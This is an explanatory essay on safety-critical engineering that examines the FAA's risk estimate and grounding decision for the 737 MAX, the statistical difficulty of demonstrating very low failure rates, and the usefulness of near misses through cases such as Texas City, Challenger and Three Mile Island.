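The FAA assessed the risk on 5 November 2018, a week after the crash, and decided it needed to act urgently, according to its review of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2020). Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order about an unsafe aircraft. In it, the FAA told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure against repeated nose-down trim and listed nine signs that might accompany the failure. The FAA meant the directive as an interim measure.

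Neither document named MCAS. The FAA's draft had named it, but the agency removed the reference before publication. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in 2019, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the name did not appear in pilots' manuals and might have confused crews in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabilizer rather than troubleshoot MCAS.

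That reasoning is partly right, because the cutout switches stop the motor whatever is driving it, but pilots first have to recognise the problem. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the long list of signs did not point clearly to MCAS, and that the failure looked quite different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring any training. Boeing did describe MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information, and newspapers reported on it within days.

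### A repair expected in six weeks

By 15 November Boeing's engineers could describe the failure accurately. Their slides for an internal safety board, included in the hearing record published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), show how one bad sensor could lead to a stabilizer too far out of trim for pilots to counter with the control column. The board classified the defect as a threat to the aircraft's safety, replacing a milder classification from nine days earlier.

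On 27 November Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. One official predicted that the new software would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish", which would have been early January. In December the FAA expected the correction by July 2019. Boeing was working towards a target of 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The second crash happened 33 days before that date.

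A team correcting flight-control software has to work slowly enough to avoid creating a new hazard, but the original hazard remains until it finishes. Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS activates and resets. As testing continued, the FAA asked for broader changes, and a full review found another, extremely rare computer fault that also required pilots to react in time. In August 2020, after more than 18 months and 60,000 hours of work by its staff, the FAA was still checking the result. Software delivered in January 2019 might have saved flight 302, but it would probably have left that other fault in place.

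Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the crashes, all with the faulty software, which brought the fleet to 387. On 30 January 2019 it told the FAA that adding MCAS did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety, and proposed that pilots need only read about it.

### How the FAA arrived at 15.4 accidents

The FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate the danger from a known defect. The results help it decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what action to take, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). On 3 December 2018, FAA staff completed a TARAM analysis for MCAS. They estimated that without a software correction, the defect would cause 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, or about 190 deaths per accident, including five people on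 the ground for every hundred on board.

The FAA's worksheet multiplies several factors, but a simplified version shows what drives the result:

accidents = aircraft × years in service × malfunctions per aircraft per year × share of crews that fail

The FAA assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that 1% of crews would fail to respond properly to a malfunction. The House Committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years. For these figures to produce 15.4 accidents, the malfunction rate must be about 0.0107 per aircraft per year, or one malfunction every 94 years for each aircraft. Across the fleet, that comes to 1,540 malfunctions over 30 years, of which crews would handle all but about 15.

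Accounts differ on whether the estimate took the November directive into account. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* suggests that the FAA issued the directive because of the 15.4 figure, but the directive came 26 days before the estimate. The FAA told FlightGlobal that other TARAM results had supported the directive. The House Committee, which the FAA briefed on the analysis, writes that the forecast of 15 crashes applied even with the directive in force. The 1% was the share of crews expected to fail after receiving it. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the other 99% were expected to react within ten seconds. The estimate of 15.4 accidents therefore assumed that the fleet never got new software but that pilots almost always followed the directive.

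### The chance of a crash before the repair

Nobody planned to fly the faulty software for 30 years, so the more useful question in December was how likely a crash was before the correction arrived. The FAA's figures can be scaled down to the 132 days between the crashes, with these assumptions:

- The fleet grew steadily from about 237 aircraft to 387, an average of 312.
- Each of the 4,800 aircraft in the forecast would fly for 30 years, or 144,000 aircraft-years in total.
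- Malfunctions occur independently and at a constant rate, regardless of the airline or the age of the aircraft.
- The 1% failure rate applies to the whole period, including the nine days before the directive.

The expected number of accidents is then

15.4 ÷ 144,000 × 312 × 132/365 ≈ 0.012,

which means a chance of about 1.2%, or one in 83. The fleet's assumed life affects this result. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45 years, and the chance falls to 0.8%.

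These small numbers explain how the same FAA form could forecast 15 crashes and still conclude that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had the new software. The Columbian reports that a result above 0.02 accidents requires the FAA to issue at least a directive. The lifetime forecast was 770 times that threshold. But if the repair took the seven months from December to July, and the fleet grew to the 560 aircraft that Boeing expected by then, the same method gives 0.026 accidents, or 0.017 with a 45-year life. The risk during the repair was therefore close to the threshold.

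That conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1%. The table keeps the implied malfunction rate and changes only the share of crews that fail.

| Share of crews that fail | Chance of at least one crash in 132 days |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% |

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he once estimated how often crews would respond wrongly to a different defect. He asked several FAA pilots, whose answers varied hugely, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable figure based on those answers and his own 35 years of experience. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative." Nobody has shown that the FAA chose the MCAS figure this way, because the agency refused to discuss the December analysis with the National Academies' experts. Those experts found that the FAA had only one recognised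 specialist in the method, and recommended that the agency collect data on how crews actually perform.

### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The next day the FAA told other countries' authorities that it had no data to draw conclusions from. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said that the agency had found "no systemic performance issues" and had no basis for grounding the aircraft.

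An FAA engineer had drafted a new risk analysis that same day. It put the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to a government inspector general's report summarised by the journalist Shepardson. An FAA official noted that this suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. With the malfunction rate implied in December and 387 aircraft in service, a 25% chance would mean that about four crews in ten fail to handle the malfunction. The engineer may have calculated the risk differently, but four in ten is far above the 1% that the FAA had relied on until then.

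On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials the recorded paths of the two flights, overlaid. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were up, which is necessary for MCAS to activate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at three o'clock that afternoon.

By Wednesday the FAA had better evidence than on Monday, and it could fairly say that it had confirmed a link between the crashes. The authorities that acted first did not have that evidence, but they considered two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months reason enough to ground it until someone could show that it was safe. The FAA instead waited for evidence of danger before grounding it. The three-day wait caused no further deaths, but if the engineer's estimate was right, the chance of another crash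 in that time was about 1.4%, more than the December figures imply for the whole 132 days.

### What the second crash implied about crews

Flight 302 was the first flight after the directive on which MCAS is known to have malfunctioned. The chance that such a flight would crash is 1% if 1% of crews fail to recover and 50% if half do, so the crash was 50 times more likely at the higher rate. Suppose that in December someone had considered only these two failure rates and thought 1% was 20 times as plausible as 50%. After the crash, that person should have thought 50% was 2.5 times as plausible as 1%.

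But one crash cannot establish the true failure rate. A rate of 20% or 90% would also be consistent with it, and even a rate of 5% would produce a crash on the first attempt one time in twenty. People are also much more likely to hear about a crash than a recovery. If nine other crews had quietly dealt with the same malfunction since November, the full record would be nine recoveries and one crash. That record is about nine times more likely if 1% of crews fail than if half do.

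It seems unlikely that nine recoveries went unnoticed, because the malfunction rate implied in December predicts only about 1.2 malfunctions across the whole fleet between the crashes, and one is known to have happened. As far as a single event can show, the FAA was roughly right about how often MCAS would malfunction and probably much too optimistic about how well crews would cope.

### The case for keeping the fleet in service

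Boeing and the FAA defended the decision mainly by saying they had followed established procedure. According to Boeing, the FAA's review board had judged the directive and the company's bulletin sufficient until the software was ready, and Boeing's own TARAM had produced the same result as the FAA's. An FAA spokesman quoted in FOX Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* said it had been clear from the beginning that the aircraft was unsafe, and that such analyses often overstate the risk to be cautious. Bahrami told the House Committee that pilots "are part of the system" and that the FAA relies on them in many other situations.

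The inspector general agreed in 2023 that the FAA had broadly followed its usual process, including when it waited for detailed data before grounding the plane, but called the process outdated (CNN, 2023). The defence is therefore accurate, but it does not show that the decision was good, because a procedure can be followed correctly and still rely on a bad number.

A stronger defence of the decision is based on the crash risk. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry estimates of one fatal crash per ten million flights for the previous 737, and an average of about one per three million for Western-built airliners in 2018. Suppose each 737 MAX made five flights a day and, apart from MCAS, was as safe as the previous 737. If 1% of crews failed, MCAS would have raised its rate to about one crash in six million flights. For a few months, it would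 have been more dangerous than the previous model but safer than the average airliner. If the 1% estimate had been sound, keeping the fleet in service would have been reasonable.

### The case for grounding it in December

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee, argued that the FAA should have grounded the aircraft once it had forecast 15 crashes, and said he knew of no other certified airliner with a forecast like that. Dickson himself called the risk unacceptable, but pointed out that the FAA had already begun to act. The forecast alone is a weaker argument for grounding than it seems, because it covered 30 years of flying without a repair, and everyone expected the repair within months. A better argument is that the safety of those months depended on the 1% figure being right, and the FAA had no good reason to believe it.

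Some of the evidence against the FAA's estimate was available to the agency in December. Two crews had faced the malfunction by then, and one of them had crashed. Neither crew had the directive, so their record does not show how well the directive worked, but it did not support an estimate of 99 successes in 100. Michael Gillen had concluded in a 2016 dissertation at the University of North Dakota that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after a sudden shock. The FAA had also estimated how well crews would cope with MCAS before its engineers first reviewed the system in detail, in January 2019.

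Boeing had stronger evidence from the 2012 simulator test, in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to react. The FAA apparently did not know of that result and was now assuming that nearly every airline crew would react within ten seconds.

There were also reasons to keep the aircraft in service. The cause was known, the fleet was still small and the directive described the right switches. The crew on 28 October had landed safely without any guidance about MCAS. These facts suggested that crews could recover and that exposure would be limited, but they did not show how often crews would succeed.

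The FAA and Boeing could have learned more in a few days by testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms. Ten crews would have been enough to distinguish a 50% failure rate from a 1% failure rate, because the chance of all ten succeeding is about 0.1% in the first case and 90% in the second. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence would have taken 29 crews without a failure, and confirming a rate below 1% would have taken about 300. A simulator cannot fully reproduce the shock of a real emergency, so the test would have somewhat underestimated the failure rate, but bad results would still have been a clear reason to ground the aircraft.

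Without a test of whether crews could cope with an MCAS malfunction, grounding the fleet was the better choice in December 2018. It would have been expensive for Boeing and the airlines, but the FAA could have lifted the grounding as soon as crews had shown that they could cope or the new software was ready. The FAA eventually scheduled simulator sessions for 13 March 2019 to evaluate Boeing's proposed training on MCAS. It grounded the fleet that same day.

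## What small failures and safe operating hours reveal about rare disasters

Minor failures help engineers prevent disasters only when both have the same causes, and in safety-critical systems they often don't. Years of operation without an accident are weaker evidence of safety than most people expect. Confirming the FAA's 1% figure for crews would have taken about 300 simulator sessions. By the same arithmetic, confirming that software fails no more than once in a billion hours would take more testing than anyone can do.

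### The rule of three

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λ = 3/n. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

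The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first serious accident there. By the rule of three, 500 treated patients without a serious accident show only that the risk was probably below 0.6% per patient, or one in 167, which would still be an unacceptable rate of injury for a radiotherapy machine.

Airliners have to meet a much stricter standard, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, it takes 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets it. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 342,000 years. The requirement is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many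 critical systems. Such a fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in its lifetime. Even if it retired without a failure, its record would only show that the rate was below 30 per billion hours.

### Why more debugging does not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years.

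A fail-fast team can improve a program by removing each fault it finds, but the last faults it must remove to make the program reliable enough for flight control may take many thousands of years to appear. Butler and Finelli projected this improvement using data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a curve to these results and extended it to the level that flight control requires. The program would reach that level after 23 corrections, but the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

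Debugging slows down like this because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system under test. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. The operators of a website can ignore a fault that rare. But if the fault can kill someone and 1,000 machines run the same program, it will do so about once every five years.

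Engineers have also tried running several separately written versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions ran once a second and each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together about once in 93 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Majority voting can still improve reliability, but nobody can calculate by how much without measuring the joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

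### Starting from what engineers already know

According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it just even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. Trusting it for much longer requires other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof that part of the code is correct.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how engineers' prior confidence in a self-driving car changes the amount of road testing needed to show that it is safe. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Using road tests alone, a manufacturer needs 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe. It would need only 69 million if its engineers had good reason, before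 the tests, to be 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, but 476 million if they were only 10% confident.

Driving 69 million miles without a death adds less confidence than it seems to. A car that was only as safe as a human driver would have a 47% chance of doing this, against 99% for the much safer car. The clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the car is very safe, which raises the odds that it is from 9 to 1 (90% confidence) to 19 to 1 (95%). The starting odds of 9 to 1 came from the engineers' confidence before the road test. If they were wrong to be so confident, as AECL was about the Therac-25's software, the 95% figure is wrong too.

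Updating the software also weakens the existing evidence of safety. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles and the manufacturer then releases a new version. Zhao and colleagues find that if there is 99% confidence that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. With 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. A team that releases every day and can't be nearly certain about each change will never accumulate the record it needs. A change in driving conditions can also weaken the evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats a move from winter to summer driving on the same roads as a new situation, where old evidence counts only as far as the assessor can defend the claim that summer is no more dangerous.

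All these calculations treat each mile or hour as an independent trial. Salako and Muhammad (2025) warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from this assumption can change the result considerably. If a fault appears only when a sensor fails just after takeoff, a thousand hours of level flight in good weather are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

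The same mathematics can also guide the release of vehicles in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which a manufacturer moves to the next stage only after safe driving has raised a deliberately pessimistic prediction of future safety. This resembles a staged release on the web, except that the manufacturer needs a case for safety before the first stage.

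### Heinrich's triangle

If disasters are too rare to measure, engineers might measure something more common instead. Herbert Heinrich, an American who studied industrial accidents, proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries. They were assuming that small failures in a factory are informative about serious ones, which is also a condition for failing fast to work.

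*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews the criticism of the triangle. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his data no longer exist and his categories were vague. The safety writer Fred Manuele argued that severe injuries often happen without any warning from smaller ones. Some studies found that minor and severe accidents have the same causes, while others found different causes.

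Even a fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths would not show that preventing the injuries prevents deaths. Suppose a factory has one death for every 300 sprained backs, year after year, because the number of people lifting boxes and the number driving trucks stay the same. Better lifting equipment would prevent sprains and change the ratio, but truck accidents would kill as many people as before.

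The best evidence for the triangle comes from American mines. In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) studied 27,466 mines, where 772 people died between 2000 and 2012, to see whether a mine's smaller incidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. The smaller incidents did predict deaths, but large mines have more incidents of every kind because more people work there. The table therefore shows how much each additional incident raised the probability of a fatal event, both before and after adjusting for hours worked.

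| Incident in the previous year | Increase before allowing for hours | Increase after allowing for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as likely | 37% |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 10% | About 1%, not significant |
| Other reportable injury | 19% | About 1%, not significant |
| Near miss | 8% | 2% |

So near misses and the worst injuries helped somewhat to predict future deaths, while ordinary injuries added almost nothing to what the size of the mine already predicted. Similarly, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data on the total recordable incident rate, the number of recordable injuries for a given number of hours worked, and found no discernible association with deaths. Because the rate varies mostly by chance, a company that judges its managers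 by it is mostly rewarding luck.

### Ninety percent fewer minor failures, almost as many deaths

An imaginary chemical plant has 1,000 minor failures a year. Of these, 950 are slips, cuts and strains, which lead to one death per 100,000 cases. The other 50 are small leaks of flammable gas. Most disperse harmlessly, but occasionally one explodes and kills several people, for an average of one death per 100 leaks. The plant can run a campaign against slips, cuts and strains, or repair its valves and alarms.

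| | Now | After the campaign | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, cuts and strains a year | 950 | 50 | 950 |
| Gas leaks a year | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| All minor failures | 1,000 | 100 | 955 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.5095 | 0.5005 | 0.0595 |

The campaign cuts minor failures by 90% but expected deaths by less than 2%. The repairs cut expected deaths by 88%, but a manager who watches total failures would hardly notice, because minor failures fall by only 4.5%.

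The mines show a milder version of the same pattern. Handling materials and using hand tools caused 42% of the injuries that kept miners off work, but neither was among the ten leading causes of death. The percentages that Moore and colleagues list imply that the two together caused less than 3% of deaths. Vehicles and conveyors caused 29% of deaths but only 10% of those injuries. Michael Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, noticed a similar split at the company in the late 1980s. He told Safety+Health, in *Examining the foundation*, that senior managers' belief in the triangle was "a huge barrier" to getting them to see it.

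### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane rating of petrol. They pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for hours without letting enough out. The level gauge covered only the bottom few feet. It showed less than 10 feet of liquid and a falling level while the tower filled to about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Hot liquid overflowed through the relief pipes and shot out of a vent stack near the ground crews' temporary offices. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

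The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries, and BP's managers took this as a sign that the site was becoming safer. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded that the rate had misled them about how well the refinery controlled its major hazards. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reached much the same conclusion about BP's other American refineries. A falling injury rate shows that fewer people are tripping or cutting their hands, not that a gauge works. Three workers died at the site in 2004 while the rate looked good.

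Yet Texas City had plenty of warnings that involved the same mechanism as the explosion. Since 1994, the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most earlier restarts. Managers did not investigate these events, and injury statistics did not include them because nobody had been hurt.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

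Investigating every warning is still not enough if engineers draw the wrong conclusion. The space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, judged that the ring could survive considerably more, and recommended flying again. Gas eroded rings on more flights, and each time engineers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, judged the damage acceptable. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

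The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the normalisation of deviance. People see something that departs from what the design allows, find a reason to accept it, and then treat it as the new normal when they judge the next departure. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, documented their reasoning and believed it, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. This goes further than the habituation of the Therac-25's operators, because the shuttle engineers could examine the damaged parts, while the operators had no way of finding out what the machine's messages meant.

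Earlier shuttle flights did show a link between cold and O-ring damage. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in such cold, and their managers overruled them, partly because one flight on a warm day had also suffered damage. That discussion left out the flights without damage, which the presidential commission on the accident later included. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer had damaged rings, as did all four colder flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%.

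A near miss shows both that something went wrong and that the system survived it. NASA gave most weight to the survival. By the rule of three, 24 flights without losing a shuttle could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a loss rate of one in eight flights. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the programme ended in 2011.

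### When near misses do predict accidents

A near miss is most useful when it starts the way a serious accident would but stops early. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Cooling water escaped, but the operators judged from their instruments that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning did not reach them. In March 1979 the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor at nearly full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

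The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since run a programme that looks for such events, known as precursors. Its analysts take each incident and ask how likely it was that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well. This turns near misses into an estimate of a disaster that has not happened yet:

accidents per year = precursors per year × chance that each becomes an accident.

If a system had ten precursors a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming an accident, it would average one accident a century. Engineers can count precursors to learn that something is wrong without waiting for an accident. They can also see which safeguard came closest to failing.

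Airlines make the same assumption when they search flight recordings for unstable approaches and other events that often come before accidents. The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018 was a precursor in this strict sense, since the same aircraft crashed the next day with the same faulty sensor and the same software. Analysis of the first flight would have shown that an off-duty pilot in the spare seat had kept it from crashing.

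Moore and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism may also explain why near misses in the mines kept some predictive power when ordinary injuries did not. Almost three quarters of the near misses were roof falls, which American mines must report even when nobody is hurt. A roof fall in an empty tunnel could have killed someone if it had happened an hour earlier, whereas an accident that strains someone's back is unlikely to have come close to killing them.

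Engineers can learn about rare disasters from some small failures but not others, and they have to know the mechanism behind a failure to tell which. This is a problem for fail-fast development, which relies on small failures to discover unknown mechanisms. The Therac-25's frequent dose-rate faults and its overdoses produced similar messages but had different causes, so counting the messages would have taught AECL little about overdoses.

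### The dispute over probabilistic risk assessment

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a precursor was to become an accident. They list the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, give each failure a probability, and add up the results. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 and the FAA's TARAM forecast for the 737 MAX were both assessments of this kind, and each depended on a number that nobody had justified.

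Leveson rejects the method for systems that contain software. She argues that nobody can give a meaningful probability that a particular software flaw will cause a serious loss, and that anyone who knew enough about a flaw to do so could fix it. Analysts therefore leave out factors they cannot quantify, such as mistaken requirements, although these may matter more than everything they include. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, an assessment had helped convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Some of them kept believing the assessment after the accident had shown it to be wrong.

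That record is damaging, but it comes only from accidents. When an assessment led engineers to fix a weakness in time, there was no accident for her to investigate. In 1975, a major American study of reactor risk identified small leaks of cooling water and operators' mistakes as large contributors to the danger. Critics rightly said its overall figures were far more precise than the evidence allowed, but it had identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island four years later.

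Leveson offers SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as an alternative. SUBSAFE accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact verifiable by observation, measurement or test. It excludes probabilities of future events because nobody can verify them. The Navy created the programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. Before then, the Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average, and in the next 54 years it lost none that SUBSAFE had certified.

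Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply to critics of this kind. Nobody knows for certain whether a safety-critical program is good enough, and they think probability is the natural way to express that doubt. Engineers who disagree about which practices are safest are disagreeing about which lead to fewer accidents, so they are already arguing about probabilities. An honest calculation will often show little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service, which they regard as a benefit of the method. They also criticise people who cite their 1993 article to argue that regulators may as well certify software without trying to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, since no one can.

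The case for SUBSAFE supports their point, because it is itself statistical. By the rule of three, 54 years without a loss imply a rate below one in 18 years. At the old rate, the chance of going that long without a loss would be less than one in 60 million. Submarines improved in other ways over those decades, and the Navy lost the *Scorpion* in 1968, before it was fully certified. Still, the record is strong evidence that the programme works.

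Both sides reject invented numbers, and neither believes that testing can prove a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Leveson is right that organisations easily treat a small probability as permission to carry on. But banning probabilities does not remove the judgement behind them. If the FAA had never written down 1%, its officials would still have assumed that nearly every crew would cope with MCAS, and nobody outside the agency could have checked that assumption afterwards. A written estimate is useful if someone has to show where it came from and it can be rejected when the evidence is missing. Littlewood and Strigini apply that test to complex software and find that no available method can justify the most demanding safety claims before the system enters service.

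## What safety-critical engineering requires of a design

Safety-critical engineering requires designers to work out before release how a system could kill someone, and to change the design until no single failure can do so. Testing cannot show that complex software fails less than once in a billion hours, so engineers concentrate on limiting the damage each failure can do. Boeing did this with MCAS after the 737 MAX crashes. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and even if it malfunctions, pilots can still fly the aircraft with the column alone.

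### From losses to constraints

Engineers first list the unacceptable losses, such as the death of a patient or passenger, and then the hazards that could lead to them. For each hazard they write a constraint, a rule that must hold whatever else goes wrong, and they change the design until it enforces every constraint.

On the Therac-25, the worst loss was a patient's death from an overdose, and the main hazard was a mismatch between the beam and the turntable. The constraint is that the beam must stay off unless the turntable is in the right position for the beam current. AECL could have written that constraint in 1976 without knowing about the editing or counter faults, and an interlock that enforced it would have protected patients from both.

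The US Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard, starting with removing it. A hospital could have removed the Therac-25's hazard by treating shallow tumours with a machine that produced only the weak electron current, although it would then have needed another machine for X-rays. If engineers cannot remove a hazard, they should make it less likely or less harmful, then add safety devices such as interlocks, then add warnings. Procedures and training come last because they depend on a person noticing the problem and acting correctly. Airlines had only a procedure between the two 737 MAX crashes, so they depended on pilots to do both.

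### Finding the hazards

One method engineers use to search for hazards is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military described in 1949. Analysts list every part, every way it can fail and what would happen next. For example, an angle-of-attack sensor might send no signal or a false one, and the false one is worse because the computers may keep using it. FMEA is good at finding dangerous single failures, but it easily misses accidents that need two failures at once and accidents like those at Tyler, where no part broke.

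Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts start with an accident and work back to its causes, joining them with "and" if the accident requires all of them and with "or" if any one is enough. For the first version of MCAS, one branch needs only two causes. The aircraft dives if a sensor reads falsely high and the crew does not respond in time.

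Analysts calculate the probability of an "and" in a fault tree by multiplying the probabilities of its causes, which is valid only if the causes are independent. On the 737 MAX, the sensor failure and a slow pilot response were not independent, because the failed sensor also set off the stick shaker and distorted the captain's instruments, which made a slow response more likely. A fault tree also contains only the causes that someone thought of, and AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 left out programming errors.

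Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen without a broken part. It treats an accident as a failure of control and has four steps:

1. Name the losses, hazards and constraints.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
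4. Work out how each dangerous case could arise, for example from a false reading or a pilot's mistaken idea of what the aircraft is doing.

The third step might give these results for MCAS's nose-down command.

| Unsafe command | What could happen |
|---|---|
| MCAS omits it | The control column feels too light as the aircraft nears a stall |
| MCAS gives it needlessly | The nose drops in normal flight |
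| MCAS repeats it too soon | The aircraft goes further out of trim before the pilots have undone the last movement |
| MCAS continues it too long | The pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column |

Such a table is easy to write after two crashes. STPA cannot guarantee that analysts will find every hazard, and they will miss some if they draw the control structure badly. It also gives no probabilities, so designers need another way to decide whether two sensors are enough. Boeing's engineers asked in 2015 and 2016 what a false reading would do, but they got wrong or complacent answers, which no method of asking questions can prevent by itself.

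Most large projects combine methods. For the redesigned MCAS, Boeing used FMEA, fault trees and a functional hazard assessment, according to the FAA. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers take each function, such as trimming the aircraft, and judge how bad the effects would be if that function were lost or misbehaved.

### How aviation ties severity to probability

The basic principle, set out in the FAA's guidance *AC 25.1309-1* since 1982, is that the more severe a failure's effect, the less likely the failure must be. The classes below come from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for new airliner designs. The rule gives the allowed frequencies in words, and the numerical limits are those engineers customarily use.

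| Class | Effect | Allowed frequency | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew; possible injuries | Several times in the life of a fleet, but not expected on any one aircraft | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious injury or death for a few people other than the flight crew | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 10 million |
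| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in a billion |

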